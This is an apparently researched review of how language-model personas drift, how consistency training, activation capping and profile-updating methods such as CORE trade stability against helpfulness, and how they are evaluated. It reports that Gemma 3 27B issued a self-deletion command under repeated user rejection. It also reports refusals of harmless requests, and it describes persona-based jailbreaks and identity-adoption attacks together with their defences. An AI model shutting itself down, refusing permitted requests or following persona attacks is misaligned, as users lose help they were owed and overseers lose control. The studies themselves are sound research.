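PHASE-Tree classifies emotional tendencies as personality, so Nadia's hopelessness would probably go there. If each weekly message counted as an episode, ten weeks would be too short to change it. Her prompt would describe a hopeless person in a hopeful mood, which may be about right for someone who has just started to recover. But the mood layer records whatever emotion the dialogue shows, without requiring a cause, so an overnight cure would be recorded immediately and shape her next reply.

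### Does updating the character help?

The PHASE-Tree researchers tested their system on LongEvoRoleBench, a benchmark they built from eight existing collections of dialogue. Four of the collections cover *Friends*, *The Office*, *Star Trek* and the Harry Potter books, following six main characters in each. The model has to write a character's next line, and some tests use only the later seasons or books, when the characters may have changed a great deal.

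In the main experiments, the researchers changed only the prompt given to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and did not train the model. GPT-4.1 scored each line from 1 to 5 for adherence to the character's profile and for fit with the conversation. The researchers also repeated the adherence scoring against the original character description. The table gives averages over the four long series.

| What the prompt contained | Adherence to the PHASE-Tree profile | Adherence to the original description | Fit with the conversation |
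|---|---|---|---|
| No profile | 2.33 | 2.33 | 3.32 |
| Original description | 2.45 | 3.37 | 2.77 |
| Description rewritten by a model | 2.99 | 3.07 | 3.47 |
| Structured profile, never updated | 2.90 | 3.05 | 3.33 |
| Structured profile with slow persona updates | 2.89 | 2.98 | 3.36 |
| Full PHASE-Tree | 3.00 | 2.94 | 3.70 |

The second row is the most worrying for anyone who uses a fixed description as a training target. Lines written from the original description had the best adherence when GPT-4.1 judged them against that same description, but they fitted the conversation worst, even compared with lines written without a profile. The researchers attribute the high adherence to catchphrases and stock mannerisms in the original descriptions, which the model can copy and the judge can recognize. A consistency reward based on such a description would favour these lines, although nobody trained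 a model with one here.

The full system produced the lines that best fitted the conversation, but almost none of the improvement came from the slow updates with the elaborate thresholds. Adding them to a frozen profile raised fit from 3.33 to 3.36 and left adherence about the same. Fit rose to 3.70 with the two fast layers, which record what has happened in the scene and how the character feels.

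This may partly reflect what the benchmark measures. Most lines in a sitcom depend more on the last few exchanges than on whether the speaker has matured since the first season. A fairer test of the slow updates would use only scenes where an outdated profile leads to the wrong reply, such as those involving Chandler's marriage.

The researchers also tried to put the character's state into the model's weights. A second network read the profile and produced an adapter, a small set of extra weights that the model used in place of the text. Fit dropped to 3.43 and was nearly the same whether the adapter came from the full PHASE-Tree profile or a frozen one. The researchers think the adapter loses the fine detail that separates the two profiles. Developers who train a persona into a model could have the same problem, since a character's current circumstances are this kind of detail.

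### Deciding whether the cause was enough

These methods all need a judge, usually a language model, to decide whether an event is a good enough reason for a persona to change. There is little evidence that models can do this.

Zhu and colleagues had no human ratings for their whole-session rubric, which covers justifying events, but they had two other models rescore a sample of the conversations. The new rankings of the 16 models correlated with the original judge's at 0.84 or higher for single replies and for the satisfaction of particular users, but at only 0.70 and 0.53 for whole sessions. These last two correlations are for the overall session score, so the disagreement about emotional development alone could be larger or smaller.

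Another of their experiments shows how easily wording can sway a judge. They rewrote the character's side of five real conversations in a good version and a dull version. The events, facts and user messages, and so anything that could have justified a change, were the same in both. Four models then continued each version. Replies written after the dull version averaged 4.30 when the judge saw them after that version, but 3.85 when it saw the same replies after the good one. The judge was rating general quality, but one that also had to rate emotional development would be swayed in the same way.

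The PHASE-Tree audit is the closest thing to a human test of sufficient cause. Three people reviewed 152 changes the system had accepted, looking at the old entry, the new entry and the evidence for each change. By majority vote, they found 77.6% of the changes fully supported, 22.4% partly supported and none unsupported. Under a stricter standard that also considered how precisely the new entry was worded, 65.1% were fully supported. The reviewers agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.47 on the first standard and 0.43 on the second.

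So people can disagree about whether a change was fully justified even when they see the evidence for it. The system also selected that evidence, which makes a change look better supported than it might to someone who had watched the whole series.

In a separate check, people rated 200 generated lines, and their scores correlated with GPT-4.1's at 0.59 for adherence and 0.65 for fit. Neither rating measured whether a change in the character had a sufficient cause.

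The audit also covered only accepted changes, so it could show whether the system changed characters too readily but not whether it changed them too rarely. Measuring rigidity would require asking reviewers which of the proposals rejected by the thresholds, and which scenes where GPT-4.1 proposed nothing, should have changed the character.

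## What adherence costs in helpfulness and instruction following

A model can play its character well and still be worse at doing what the user wants. Researchers have measured this decline most thoroughly in models that are prompted rather than trained to play a character. *Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) compared seven models with and without a character over conversations of more than 100 rounds, where a round is one user message and one reply.

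### Eight characters over a hundred rounds

The eight characters came from an existing role-playing benchmark and included Gaston from *Beauty and the Beast*, Michael Scott from *The Office*, the vampire Lestat and the spaceship computer HAL 9000. The system prompt described the character in a paragraph and told the model to stay in character even if the user asked whether it was an AI. The models were Gemini 2.5 Flash, plus one small and one large version each of Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama-Nemotron.

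The researchers used two kinds of conversation. One was an interview about the character, with questions such as "Where did you grow up, and how has that shaped who you are today?" The other used questions real people had asked chatbots, on topics such as shortbread recipes or four days in Lyon. Holding a new 100-round conversation for every test question would have taken too many resources, so they cut each finished conversation at ten points and asked the test questions after each cut. This let them compare a model's answer at the start with its answer to the same question after 102 rounds.

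The test questions included 310 general instructions, such as converting a decimal number to binary, and 294 from IFBench, a benchmark whose constraints a program can check ("use at least four different coordinating conjunctions"). Another 450 came from XSTest, which mixes harmful requests with ones that only sound harmful, such as how to kill a Python script. The table shows how the results for models with a character changed as the conversations got longer.

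| | Interviews about the character | Everyday questions |
|---|---|---|
| Staying in character | Significantly worse only in the last rounds | Worse from about round 7, with no recovery |
| General instructions | Start below the same model without a character, then catch up | Improve, then decline |
| Checkable constraints (IFBench) | Mostly below the model without a character, with no clear trend | Mostly below, until the model without a character gets worse too |
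| Refusing harmful requests | More often | More often, but less so than in interviews |
| Refusing harmless requests | More often | Less often |

Luz de Araujo and colleagues conclude that staying in character trades off against following instructions. Models with a character were initially worse at following instructions than models without one, and the gap narrowed as the character faded. By the end of the conversations, the number of word patterns that distinguished replies with a character from replies without one had fallen by 41%.

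The trade-off doesn't explain all the results, though. On IFBench, the gap in everyday conversations closed partly because the model without a character got worse, and most of the changes since the start of the conversation weren't statistically significant. In the interviews, refusals of harmless requests rose as the character faded, whereas the trade-off would lead us to expect them to fall.

Two of the printed replies suggest why. At the start of its interview, Gemma 3 27B, playing the witch Mary Sibley, gave advice on staging a massacre for a TV show. After 102 rounds, it refused in the voice of a standard assistant. Gemini, playing the sarcastic teenager Juno MacGuff, refused to give Minnie Mouse's address, saying she wasn't "some Disney character's personal assistant". Without a character, Gemini explained that Minnie lives in a cartoon world. So a model can refuse a harmless request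 either because it is playing a character or because it has stopped playing one.

Some of the loss in helpfulness and instruction following comes from the model playing the character as prompted. HAL's profile includes the catchphrase "I'm sorry, Dave. I'm afraid I can't do that", so a model that plays HAL accurately may be unhelpful. A developer who wants a witty tutor would choose a profile that conflicts less with tutoring, so results from these eight characters may overstate the loss.

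How much helpfulness drops on general instructions is also uncertain. An LLM judge compared each reply with a reference answer, but it agreed with one of the researchers on 58% of 50 comparisons, barely above chance (kappa 0.12). The researchers attribute the low agreement to pairs in which both answers were equally good. IFBench is better evidence because a program scores the replies, and the models with a character were less accurate there too in most rounds.

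Larger models had smaller gaps. The researchers sorted the models into three sizes, with Gemini alone at the top, and estimated that each step up narrowed the gap by about 9 points out of 100 on general instructions and 1.5 on IFBench. The gap was still significant for Gemini. The conversations were synthetic, so the results don't show whether users would have preferred Juno or a better answer.

### What would change if the character didn't fade

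These results come from prompting alone, so their implications for training are inferred. A model trained to stay in character might keep the gap it had in the first round. As an invented example, suppose a character lowers instruction following by 10 points at the start, and this loss shrinks steadily to zero by round 100. The average loss is then 5 points. A consistency reward that eliminated drift would keep the loss at 10 points throughout, doubling the average.

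The difference would be much smaller for most users because few conversations last that long. The test conversations were longer than 99.99% of those in WildChat, a large collection of real chats with language models. In a ten-round chat, the untrained model's average loss would already be about 9.5 points, so training could add only about half a point.

Training might also reduce the initial drop in helpfulness and instruction following, since a model that practises converting numbers to binary while playing Gaston could get better at both. Abdulhai and colleagues didn't measure how helpful their trained models were in character, so their results can't settle this.

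### Rewarding right answers under many personas

A model's accuracy on maths problems can depend a great deal on whom the prompt tells it to be. Oh, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *PerMix-RLVR*, tested models under 16 personas, including science experts, people with different levels of education and people in various jobs, and measured stability as

stability = accuracy under the worst persona / accuracy under the best persona

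A stability score of 1 means the persona makes no difference. On MATH500, a set of hard maths problems, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct got 46.0% right under its best persona and 28.6% under its worst, which gives a stability of about 0.62.

Developers often train models on maths using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the final answer and pays 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The reward ignores style but can still wear a persona away, because some styles produce right answers more often than others. In the researchers' simplified model, training changes how often each style appears as follows:

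new share of a style ∝ old share × [1 + (e^(1/β) − 1) × μ]

Here μ is the original model's chance of answering correctly in that style, and β sets how strongly training holds the model to its original behaviour. The shares are then rescaled to sum to 1.

As a made-up example, suppose that a prompt to act as a kindergartener makes a model write childishly 80% of the time and plainly the other 20%. Suppose also that childish answers are right 10% of the time and plain answers 80%. With β at 0.5, training would raise accuracy from 24% to 70% and cut childish replies from 80% to 52%, even though the reward doesn't measure childishness.

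A comparison of released models is consistent with this. An LLM judge rated Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct more convincing as a kindergartener than Qwen3-32B, a larger model trained with RLVR, in 50.2% of comparisons and less convincing in 33.0%. But the two models differ in much more than RLVR.

In a controlled experiment, Oh and colleagues then trained copies of the Llama model on grade-school maths problems. Some copies were trained with ordinary RLVR and others with PerMix-RLVR, which adds a randomly chosen persona to the system prompt of each problem. Both methods reward only the answer. None of the training personas appeared in the tests. The last column shows how well each model stayed in character on PersonaGym, a separate role-playing benchmark.

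| Training | MATH500, worst persona | MATH500, average | Stability | Staying in character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.6% | 42.5% | 0.619 | 3.19 |
| Supervised, ordinary solutions | 30.3% | 34.6% | 0.805 | 2.53 |
| Supervised, personas in the prompt and solutions rewritten to match | 24.8% | 37.4% | 0.591 | 3.31 |
| RLVR | 34.0% | 46.8% | 0.675 | 3.06 |
| PerMix-RLVR | 41.0% | 47.1% | 0.818 | 3.41 |

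Ordinary RLVR made the model more accurate but a little worse at staying in character. PerMix-RLVR improved both, which is good evidence that a model doesn't have to lose one to gain the other. But the researchers give no error bars for the PersonaGym scores, so the smaller differences in the last column may be due to chance.

Their theory explains the gain in accuracy better than the improvement in playing personas. The formula also applies when the persona is in the prompt, as in the kindergartener example, so it predicts that PerMix-RLVR would make childish replies to maths problems less common there too. The part of the objective that keeps the model close to its original behaviour may counter this, because when the prompt contains a persona, it keeps the model close to how the original played that persona. That still wouldn't explain why the trained model plays personas better than the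 original.

Of the five models, the supervised one trained on rewritten solutions is the closest to a model trained for adherence. It stayed in character better than the untrained model, but its average accuracy was 5.1 points lower. Supervised training on the ordinary solutions lowered accuracy by 7.9 points, so the loss seems to come from training on these solutions rather than from the persona, and writing them in character made it smaller.

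Stability is a poor target by itself, because a model that ignored personas would get a perfect stability score of 1. The highest stability score on MATH500 was 0.880, from another supervised model, which was trained on prompts with personas but ordinary solutions. Its average accuracy was only 34.2%, so it did about equally badly under every persona.

PerMix-RLVR also needs answers that a program can check. No program can check whether a simulated patient was right to open up, so it's unclear how much the method would help with the personas that Abdulhai and colleagues trained.

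### Twenty rejections in a row

In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer a prompt surrounded by distracting or hostile context as it would answer the prompt alone, and reported almost no downside. This differs from consistency training that rewards a model for matching a profile. They wanted to preserve the model's default assistant persona.

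The test case was Gemma 3 27B, which reacts badly to repeated rejection. The model received a puzzle or an everyday request, and for 20 turns the user rejected every reply with messages like "I don't think that's right, try again". Another model rated each reply for frustration from 0 to 10. By turn 20, 89.3% of the replies to puzzles scored 5 or more. When the system prompt included a command the model could use to delete itself, the model used it in 47% of the puzzle conversations.

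In a post on the forum LessWrong about the same work, Shah reports that rewriting Gemma's earlier replies to sound calm helped only briefly, and that frustration returned within five to seven turns.

Training did fix Gemma's frustration. The researchers collected 1,868 points at which it had appeared and paired each history of rejections with a calm reply that the same model had written to the original question without that history. They sometimes adjusted the reply's tone. After one pass through these examples, mixed with ordinary instruction data, no reply at turn 20 scored 5 or more, and the model never deleted itself in the puzzle conversations. In Shah's example, the puzzle is about the price of a bat and a ball, and the user has rejected the answer thirteen times. The untrained model replies that it is shutting down, while the trained one works through the algebra again and gets the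 right answer, five cents.

The researchers conclude that the training did not measurably reduce capability. Accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell from 78.6% to 77.5% on 1,000 questions, a drop small enough to be chance. The score on MT-Bench, which tests conversations with follow-up requests, fell from 9.48 to 9.10, the lowest of any version they trained, while a control version trained only on ordinary instructions scored 9.56. With 80 test prompts, this drop may also be chance, but MT-Bench is closer to everyday helpfulness than MMLU, so a small loss of helpfulness remains possible.

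Nobody tested whether the trained model still accepts valid feedback. The user's rejections contained no information, and the model was trained to give the reply it would have given if the user had never objected. If the user had written at turn 12, "Sorry, I misread it, the total is $1.20", the right answer would have changed to ten cents, but a training target built the same way would still be five cents. Shah lists the blunt rejections as a limitation and suggests trying users who ask clarifying questions or propose small edits. An easy first step would be to add one informative message to the 20 empty ones.

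The tests they did run don't suggest that the model became less responsive. On questions that came with a misleading argument, its rate of biased answers rose by 14.4 points. The researchers think it had learned to engage politely with other points of view when it should have disagreed. This is the opposite of rigidity, but a model that gives in to bad arguments more often won't necessarily accept good ones.

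The effect on refusals is unclear because two of the paper's tables conflict. In one, the share of harmful requests that the model refused rose from 49% to 87%, but the other gives the same figures as the share of attacks that succeeded. Shah's post matches the first table. If the second were right, the training would have made the model less safe.

A related experiment by the same team did produce a kind of rigidity. A list of harmless biographical facts in the prompt can lead a model to take on the identity of the person described, including that person's views. The researchers trained a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model on 200 examples that paired facts about Hitler with the answers the model gave when those facts weren't in the prompt. Before training, 32 facts about a person made the model adopt a harmful figure's identity 93% of the time and a benign figure's 97%. After training, it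 adopted none of the 44 identities tested, including Einstein and Shakespeare. Training on facts about Gandhi instead had the same effect.

This is an effective defence against an attack that uses personas. But a teacher who pastes in a page of facts about Marie Curie so that pupils can interview her might now get answers only from the assistant persona. The researchers didn't test whether the model would still play Curie if someone explicitly asked it to.

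### A floor under the assistant persona

*Activation capping*, which *The Assistant Axis* introduces, keeps a model close to its default persona without any training. The researchers had models answer the same questions as themselves and as hundreds of characters, then took the difference between the average internal activations in the two cases. This difference is a direction, the assistant axis, and a reply's position along it shows how far the model is acting as its usual self. Capping sets a floor under that position while the model writes:

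h ← h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here h is the model's activations at one layer, v is the axis (scaled to length 1), h·v is the position and τ is the floor. With a floor of 10, the rule adds 4 to a position of 6 and leaves a position of 14 unchanged.

The researchers applied this to several neighbouring layers of Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B and tested it on 1,100 prompts that use a persona to extract harmful answers. Harmful replies fell by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on four benchmarks covering instruction following, general knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence. But they chose the floor and the layers by comparing many settings on these same tests, so the results would probably be a little worse on new ones.

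None of the four benchmarks tests how a model responds when a user corrects it or asks for a different voice, and capping could make it less responsive to both. The content of the user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in where replies fell on the axis. Messages that moved models away from the assistant end included attempts to make a model talk about its inner life and requests for a particular writer's voice, such as making a passage "rougher, more ironic". The user is entitled to that change of voice, but the cap resists it the same way it resists a jailbreak. A novelist might get blander drafts, which a test of formatting instructions wouldn't show.

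The sample conversations are more encouraging about emotional support. Without capping, Qwen promised an increasingly isolated user that it would be with them forever, while the capped model stayed supportive but suggested connecting with other people. The researchers replayed the user's original messages in both versions, so the capped model never had to respond to a user reacting to its replies.

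The floor also has to suit the language of the conversation. *Activation capping* calibrated in English doesn't transfer to other languages, according to *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026). If a model's ordinary replies in some language fall below the English floor, the cap will change them even when the model hasn't drifted.

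## Deciding when new evidence should revise a profile

An assistant that keeps a profile of its user needs a more selective method than activation capping, because only some messages should change the profile. *Toward Robust Personalized Alignment for LLMs* (Zhang and colleagues) describes the trade-off between overwriting real preferences and missing real changes. Its method, CORE, trains a model to decide explicitly whether each message should change the profile.

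The profile in CORE records the user's preferences, not the model's character, so the user has the final say on all of it. The difficulty is in telling what the user meant. Suppose an assistant has recorded that Priya is vegetarian, and over the next few weeks she writes:

- "I could murder a burger right now."
- "My brother's visiting, so I need a steak recipe for Saturday."
- "My doctor wants me to eat meat again, so I've started."

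Only the doctor's advice should change the profile. The burger remark could be a joke or an early sign of a change, and the steak is for her brother.

### How CORE handles a message

CORE divides the profile into slots, such as diet, budget and preferred length of explanation. Its belief about each slot is a set of probabilities for the possible values, including "unknown", so the model doesn't have to guess before the user has revealed anything. CORE also computes a confidence for each belief, which is 0 when the known values are equally likely and 1 when one value has all the probability. A belief of 0.9 vegetarian and 0.1 not vegetarian has a confidence of only 0.53.

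When a message arrives, the model scores how strongly it supports each value, and also scores the possibility that it contains no evidence about the slot. Suppose the burger remark scores 2 for "not vegetarian" and 0 for both "vegetarian" and "no evidence". (These scores are invented.) Raising e to each score and rescaling the results to sum to 1 gives "not vegetarian" a probability of 0.79 and the other two about 0.11 each. CORE then computes three measures:

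- Relevance is 1 minus the probability of "no evidence", here 0.89.
- Ambiguity is how evenly the evidence is spread over the real values. It runs from 0 to 1 and is 0.53 here.
- Conflict is how far the evidence is from the existing belief, multiplied by relevance. On a scale from 0 to 1, it is about 0.45 here.

A trained router uses these measures, the evidence and the old belief to choose one of three actions for the slot. COMMIT revises the belief based on the message. DEFER keeps the old belief because the message is relevant but unresolved, which would suit the burger example. IGNORE keeps it because the message is irrelevant or explicitly temporary, which would suit the steak example.

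The conflict measure can't separate a joke from a sincere change of mind, since both are far from the old belief. The router therefore needs other cues, such as whether the wording is "right now" or "I've started". In the implementation, its input is an encoded representation of the slot, which may preserve such wording.

After updating its beliefs, the model decides whether to answer or ask a question, such as whether Priya is eating meat again. A deferred message doesn't automatically lead to a question.

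An assistant can fulfill a request without treating it as evidence that the profile should change. Priya should get her steak recipe while the profile still lists her as vegetarian. *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark, tests whether a model can set a preference aside when appropriate. It pairs cases that have the same preference and request but different situations, so that the preference should guide only one of the two answers. Its multiple-choice version distinguishes replies that set the preference aside openly from those that do so without comment.

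### The update rule

When CORE commits a message, it updates the belief as follows:

new belief in a value ∝ old belief × e^(g × s)

Here, s is the message's evidence score for that value, and g is a gate between 0 and 1. CORE then rescales the beliefs to sum to 1. DEFER and IGNORE set the gate to 0. After COMMIT, the model computes the gate from relevance, ambiguity, conflict and its confidence in the old belief, using learned weights.

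Take a belief of 0.9 vegetarian and 0.1 not, and a message that scores 0 for vegetarian and 2 for not.

| Gate | Vegetarian | Not vegetarian |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 0.3 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 1, then 1 again for a second such message | 0.14 | 0.86 |

With a gate of 1, the weight on "not vegetarian" grows from 0.1 to 0.1 × e², or 0.74, while the weight on "vegetarian" stays at 0.9. Dividing 0.9 by the total of 1.64 gives "vegetarian" a probability of 0.55. So even after a full update, "vegetarian" is still the likelier value, and an assistant that acted on it would recommend vegetarian food to someone who has just said she eats meat. Overturning a 0.9 belief in one turn takes a score difference of at least 2.2. A plain statement ought to produce a difference that large, but the rule weighs it as evidence and doesn't guarantee that it will.

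The rule also shows why a system shouldn't update on everything. If every burger joke passed through a gate of 0.3, the belief in "vegetarian" would fall to 0.45 after the fourth joke. Zhang and colleagues show more generally that if a system applies every message in full, and unsupported messages tend to favour the wrong value, the log odds of the right value fall on average by at least a fixed amount per turn.

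DEFER has the opposite weakness, because CORE keeps no lasting record of deferred evidence. If Priya gives one weak hint a week, the router can reconsider a hint only while the message is still in the model's context, which held 8,000 tokens in these experiments. Ten hints spread over ten weeks could leave the belief unchanged at 0.90. The hidden tracker that Zong and colleagues built for fictional characters would have accumulated them. Zhang and colleagues concede that their policy may delay adaptation when a genuine change is "weakly expressed".

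### A reward that penalizes both errors

Zhang and colleagues first trained the model with supervised learning on labelled conversations, then with PPO. The reward for each turn was

0.35 × correct action + 0.30 × accurate belief + 0.25 × reply quality + 0.10 × good use of questions

The first two parts discourage both needless change and excess caution. If each part is scored from 0 to 1, the model can lose up to 0.65 by writing the burger joke into Priya's profile (0.35 for the wrong action and 0.30 for the wrong belief). It can lose the same amount by ignoring her doctor's advice. Because these losses are equal, the threshold for accepting a correction is one half, whereas a reward for adherence alone would put it at 1.

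The part of the reward for questions also discourages both hasty updates and using questions to avoid an update. It rewards asking when the evidence is unresolved and penalizes asking when the evidence is clear. The part for reply quality rewards answers that suit the user, so it discourages either error only if the error shows in the reply.

How well this balance works depends on the training conversations. A message was labeled COMMIT if it was relevant, meant to last, unambiguous and not in unresolved conflict with an earlier preference. COMMIT labels made up 43.8% of the labels in ALOE, a dataset in which users reveal their preferences gradually, and 39.5% in Persona-Chat, where each character's profile is fixed. The model therefore had plenty of practice at updating. But most of those updates probably added a new preference, such as a liking for short answers, which is different from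 dropping an old one. Zhang and colleagues don't report how many labels involved a reversal.

Their strongest baseline, RLPA, had no such practice. Zhao, Sui and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Evolve with Users*, trained a model through conversations with simulated users. At every turn the model wrote down its current guess at the user's profile and earned a reward for overlap with the true one:

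2 × number of matching entries / (entries in the guess + entries in the true profile)

A second reward measured how well the reply suited the guessed profile. The model learned to build a profile from scratch, but because the simulated users' preferences never changed, it was never rewarded for dropping an entry that had become outdated.

### Results on standard tests and under pressure

Zhang and colleagues compared CORE with other methods by applying them all to the same model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They had GPT-5.1 rate how well each reply fitted what the user had revealed so far, then converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 100.

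| Method | Persona-Chat | ALOE |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 42.0 | 22.0 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 49.4 | 36.2 |
| DPO | 51.3 | 64.3 |
| Retrieving five snippets of earlier conversation | 53.1 | 32.2 |
| MemoryBank, a written long-term memory | 59.1 | 72.3 |
| RLPA | 65.1 | 75.8 |
| CORE | 76.5 | 82.9 |

They then built a benchmark, PERSIST, to test whether a model keeps a well-established preference when later messages push against it. Its held-out set contains 1,200 synthetic conversations of about 13 turns. The user establishes preferences over about three turns, gives partial or passing cues for about four, and then applies pressure for about six. The pressure takes one of six forms, including appeals to authority, urgency and the user's relationship with the assistant.

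CORE's replies kept the established preference in 80.8% of the confrontations, compared with 71.9% for RLPA and 68.4% for MemoryBank. CORE avoided giving in blindly in 76.4% of the pressured turns, compared with 66.1% for RLPA and 62.8% for MemoryBank. On average, its belief assigned 10.1% of the probability to wrong values, compared with 12.6% for RLPA and 18.6% for supervised fine-tuning.

PERSIST mostly tests stability. Its list of acceptable behaviours includes adapting to a well-grounded change, but its three main scores are for keeping a preference, resisting pressure and asking when something is unclear. An assistant that froze the profile after the third turn and recited it when challenged would do very well on the first two.

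CORE performs worse when parts of it are removed. Without the COMMIT, DEFER and IGNORE actions, unsupported updates rose from 11.3% to 22.9% and the alignment score fell from 82.9 to 78.8. Without the option to ask, the share of cases where the model should have asked and didn't rose from 18.4% to 42.7%. Labelling a message correctly also helped less than controlling what gets into the profile. A version that learned to name the right action but had no belief for the action to update scored 80.0 for alignment. When messages conflicted with the profile, it avoided unsupported commitments 72.1% of the time, compared with 82.7% for the full system.

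CORE has the same alignment score (82.9) and update accuracy (71.7) on both ALOE and PERSIST. This is odd because supervised fine-tuning's alignment score is 36.2 on ALOE and 76.2 on PERSIST. One set of results may be mislabeled, which makes the tables harder to interpret, but comparisons within each table should still hold.

Eight human evaluators also compared CORE with RLPA on matched conversations, choosing CORE 62 times out of 96, RLPA 22 times, and neither 12 times. The gap was widest in conversations full of conflicting cues, where they chose CORE 24 times and RLPA 4 times. None of the three kinds of conversation they saw focused on a user who had really changed.

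### When the user has really changed

Zhang and colleagues provide the most important evidence on rigidity in a small appendix diagnostic, which tests what happens to an established preference when the user reverses it. They report the probability of the new preference after each of three turns.

| What the user does | CORE's actions | Probability of the new preference | New preference becomes the likeliest |
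|---|---|---|---|
| States a lasting change | COMMIT three times | 0.58, 0.74, 0.82 | Turn 1 |
| Hints at a change, then confirms it | DEFER, then COMMIT twice | 0.43, 0.66, 0.80 | Turn 2 |
| Departs from the preference for one task | No lasting reversal | Old preference kept | Never |
| Gives conflicting cues and doesn't resolve them | No premature reversal | Old preference kept | Never |

This is the pattern we would want. Evidence from Priya's doctor would change the profile at once, her burger joke would change it only after confirmation, and her brother's steak would not affect it. The pattern also shows that CORE hasn't simply learned to keep profiles fixed.

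However, the test seems to have been easy, judging by the numbers for the tentative change. DEFER leaves a belief untouched, so the new preference must already have had a probability of 0.43 before the user hinted at it. The old preference then had a probability of at most 0.57, so it was not well established. The figures could be averages over many cases, which would make this harder to judge. In the table, each later COMMIT multiplies the odds of the new preference by between 1.6 and 2.6. At that rate, overturning a belief of 0.9 would take three to five committed messages, and a user who had to say five times that she now eats meat would find the assistant rigid.

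Zhang and colleagues don't report the number of cases, error bars or results for other methods, so the diagnostic shows that CORE can reverse a preference but not how reliably it does. Their measure of update accuracy doesn't show this either, because it counts turns where reliable evidence confirms a preference along with turns where it changes one. On ALOE, CORE scored 71.7% on this measure and RLPA 68.8%. This gap of about 3 points is much smaller than those in keeping preferences and resisting pressure, which were 9 and 10 points, so the demonstrated gain is mostly in stability.

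A better test would add a fourth phase to PERSIST in which half the users sincerely change their minds and the other half only repeat the pressure. Counting missed updates alongside false ones would show whether CORE had become better at telling the two groups apart or only less likely to update.

Pressure is harder to handle when it comes before the user has established anything. Under this early pressure, CORE made unsupported commitments 20.9% of the time and RLPA 31.6%. CORE's rate was 11.6% when the user had already established a preference.

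### A small model, fixed slots and a model as judge

All the main results come from a model with 3 billion parameters, and Zhang and colleagues didn't train anything larger. CORE also worked on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, with alignment scores of 72.8 on Persona-Chat and 79.6 on ALOE. Size alone helps a good deal, since an untrained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 77.3 on ALOE, above the 3B model with RLPA and 5.7 points below the 3B model with CORE. It is unclear how much CORE would improve a much larger model.

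The slots are defined before the conversation starts, and CORE can add new values to a slot but not new slots. There are 10 slots for ALOE, 8 for Persona-Chat and 12 for PERSIST, and they cover 87% to 91% of the attributes users reveal. CORE also updates each slot separately, so Priya's return to meat wouldn't automatically change the profile's information about restaurants.

The GPT-5.1 judge improves on the one Abdulhai and colleagues used because it sees the conversation history and is instructed to reward adaptation when later evidence clearly establishes a lasting change. It agreed reasonably well with humans, with a kappa of 0.69 on 720 ratings. But a fair rubric can't make up for test conversations in which users seldom change. The drift figures are also indirect for methods without beliefs of their own, because a separate program had to infer a belief from their behaviour.

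### Changes that the user never states

Often the only sign that a person's preferences have changed is an event in their life. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) simulates users who talk to an assistant for six months. One user likes Socratic discussion until she becomes a chief executive. She then prefers direct frameworks but never says so. When she later asks whether it is better to be respected or liked, the assistant must choose among five replies, one of which suits her old preference.

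All 25 models did worse on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, by 2.7 points on average. When they were wrong, they picked the outdated reply 29.2% of the time, compared with the 25% expected if errors were spread evenly. Both effects are modest. Overall accuracy was low partly because Li and her co-authors kept only questions that five models had got wrong without the conversation history. The models received no special training, so the failure doesn't depend on a consistency reward.

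A follow-up on 200 questions suggests that the models' errors weren't simply due to failing to find the relevant information. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon scored 27.0% and 58.0% when given only the relevant conversations, no better than with the full six months of conversations. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised their scores by 22 and 11 points.

However, an assistant should not necessarily infer a new preference from an event. To set the rate of change in their simulation, Li and colleagues surveyed 160 people over 13 weeks, before and after events they had planned. Only 17.5% of 470 events were followed by a substantial change, defined as two to five of six related preferences moving by at least three points on a seven-point scale. By that measure, an assistant that revised the profile after every event would usually be wrong. If assuming a change that didn't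 happen is as bad as missing one that did, the assistant should assume a change only when the user's other remarks are nearly five times as likely after a change as without one. Often it is sensible to ask the user, which CORE allows and a multiple-choice test doesn't.

A preference can also fade without any event. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026), a benchmark built from records of what people engaged with online, distinguishes between preferences that later behaviour reinforces, preferences that diminish, and preferences that appear in a short burst. CORE cannot record a diminishing preference, because if the user stops mentioning jazz, no message contains evidence about jazz and the belief doesn't change.

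Decay over time is a simple remedy. Lim, Li and Stein (2026), in *AdaHome*, built a smart home assistant that remembers which devices the user wanted on or off. It finds up to ten similar past requests and gives each a weight of

similarity³ × e^(−0.1 × days since the request)

so a memory loses half its weight in a week. Suppose the user asks for a cosy room every evening, always with the lamp on, and the ten memories are the last ten evenings. One evening with the lamp off gets about 15% of the total weight, too little to change the prediction. After four such evenings in a row, the lamp stays off. In multi-turn tests the system matched the user's preferences 88% of the time, compared with 52.5% for a version that put past interactions in the prompt. Lim and colleagues used the same size of model as CORE and didn't retrain it. The weakness is that an explicit instruction counts as only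 one vote, so "never leave that lamp on again" might take four evenings to work.

The right amount of caution also varies between people. *PreCoMem* (2026), a memory system for long conversations, estimates how stable a user's preferences have been and requires stronger evidence before updating a stable user's profile, because the relative harm of false and missed updates differs between users. Such a system could still be slow to register the first big change in a settled person's life. *Prediction Is Not Memory* (2026) has a similar problem. Its gate treats a new interest as risky if it fits the user's recent behaviour but not the long-term profile, as a genuine change does at first, and in practice it often blocks risky entries completely.

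### Using the revised profile

Correcting the profile helps only if the model uses the new entry. In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave models conversations in which users explicitly updated a preference, then asked for the current one. Models often answered with an old value. When Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B made this mistake, a simple classifier reading their internal activations still gave the current value an average probability of more than 80%, so the models had the information but selected the wrong item.

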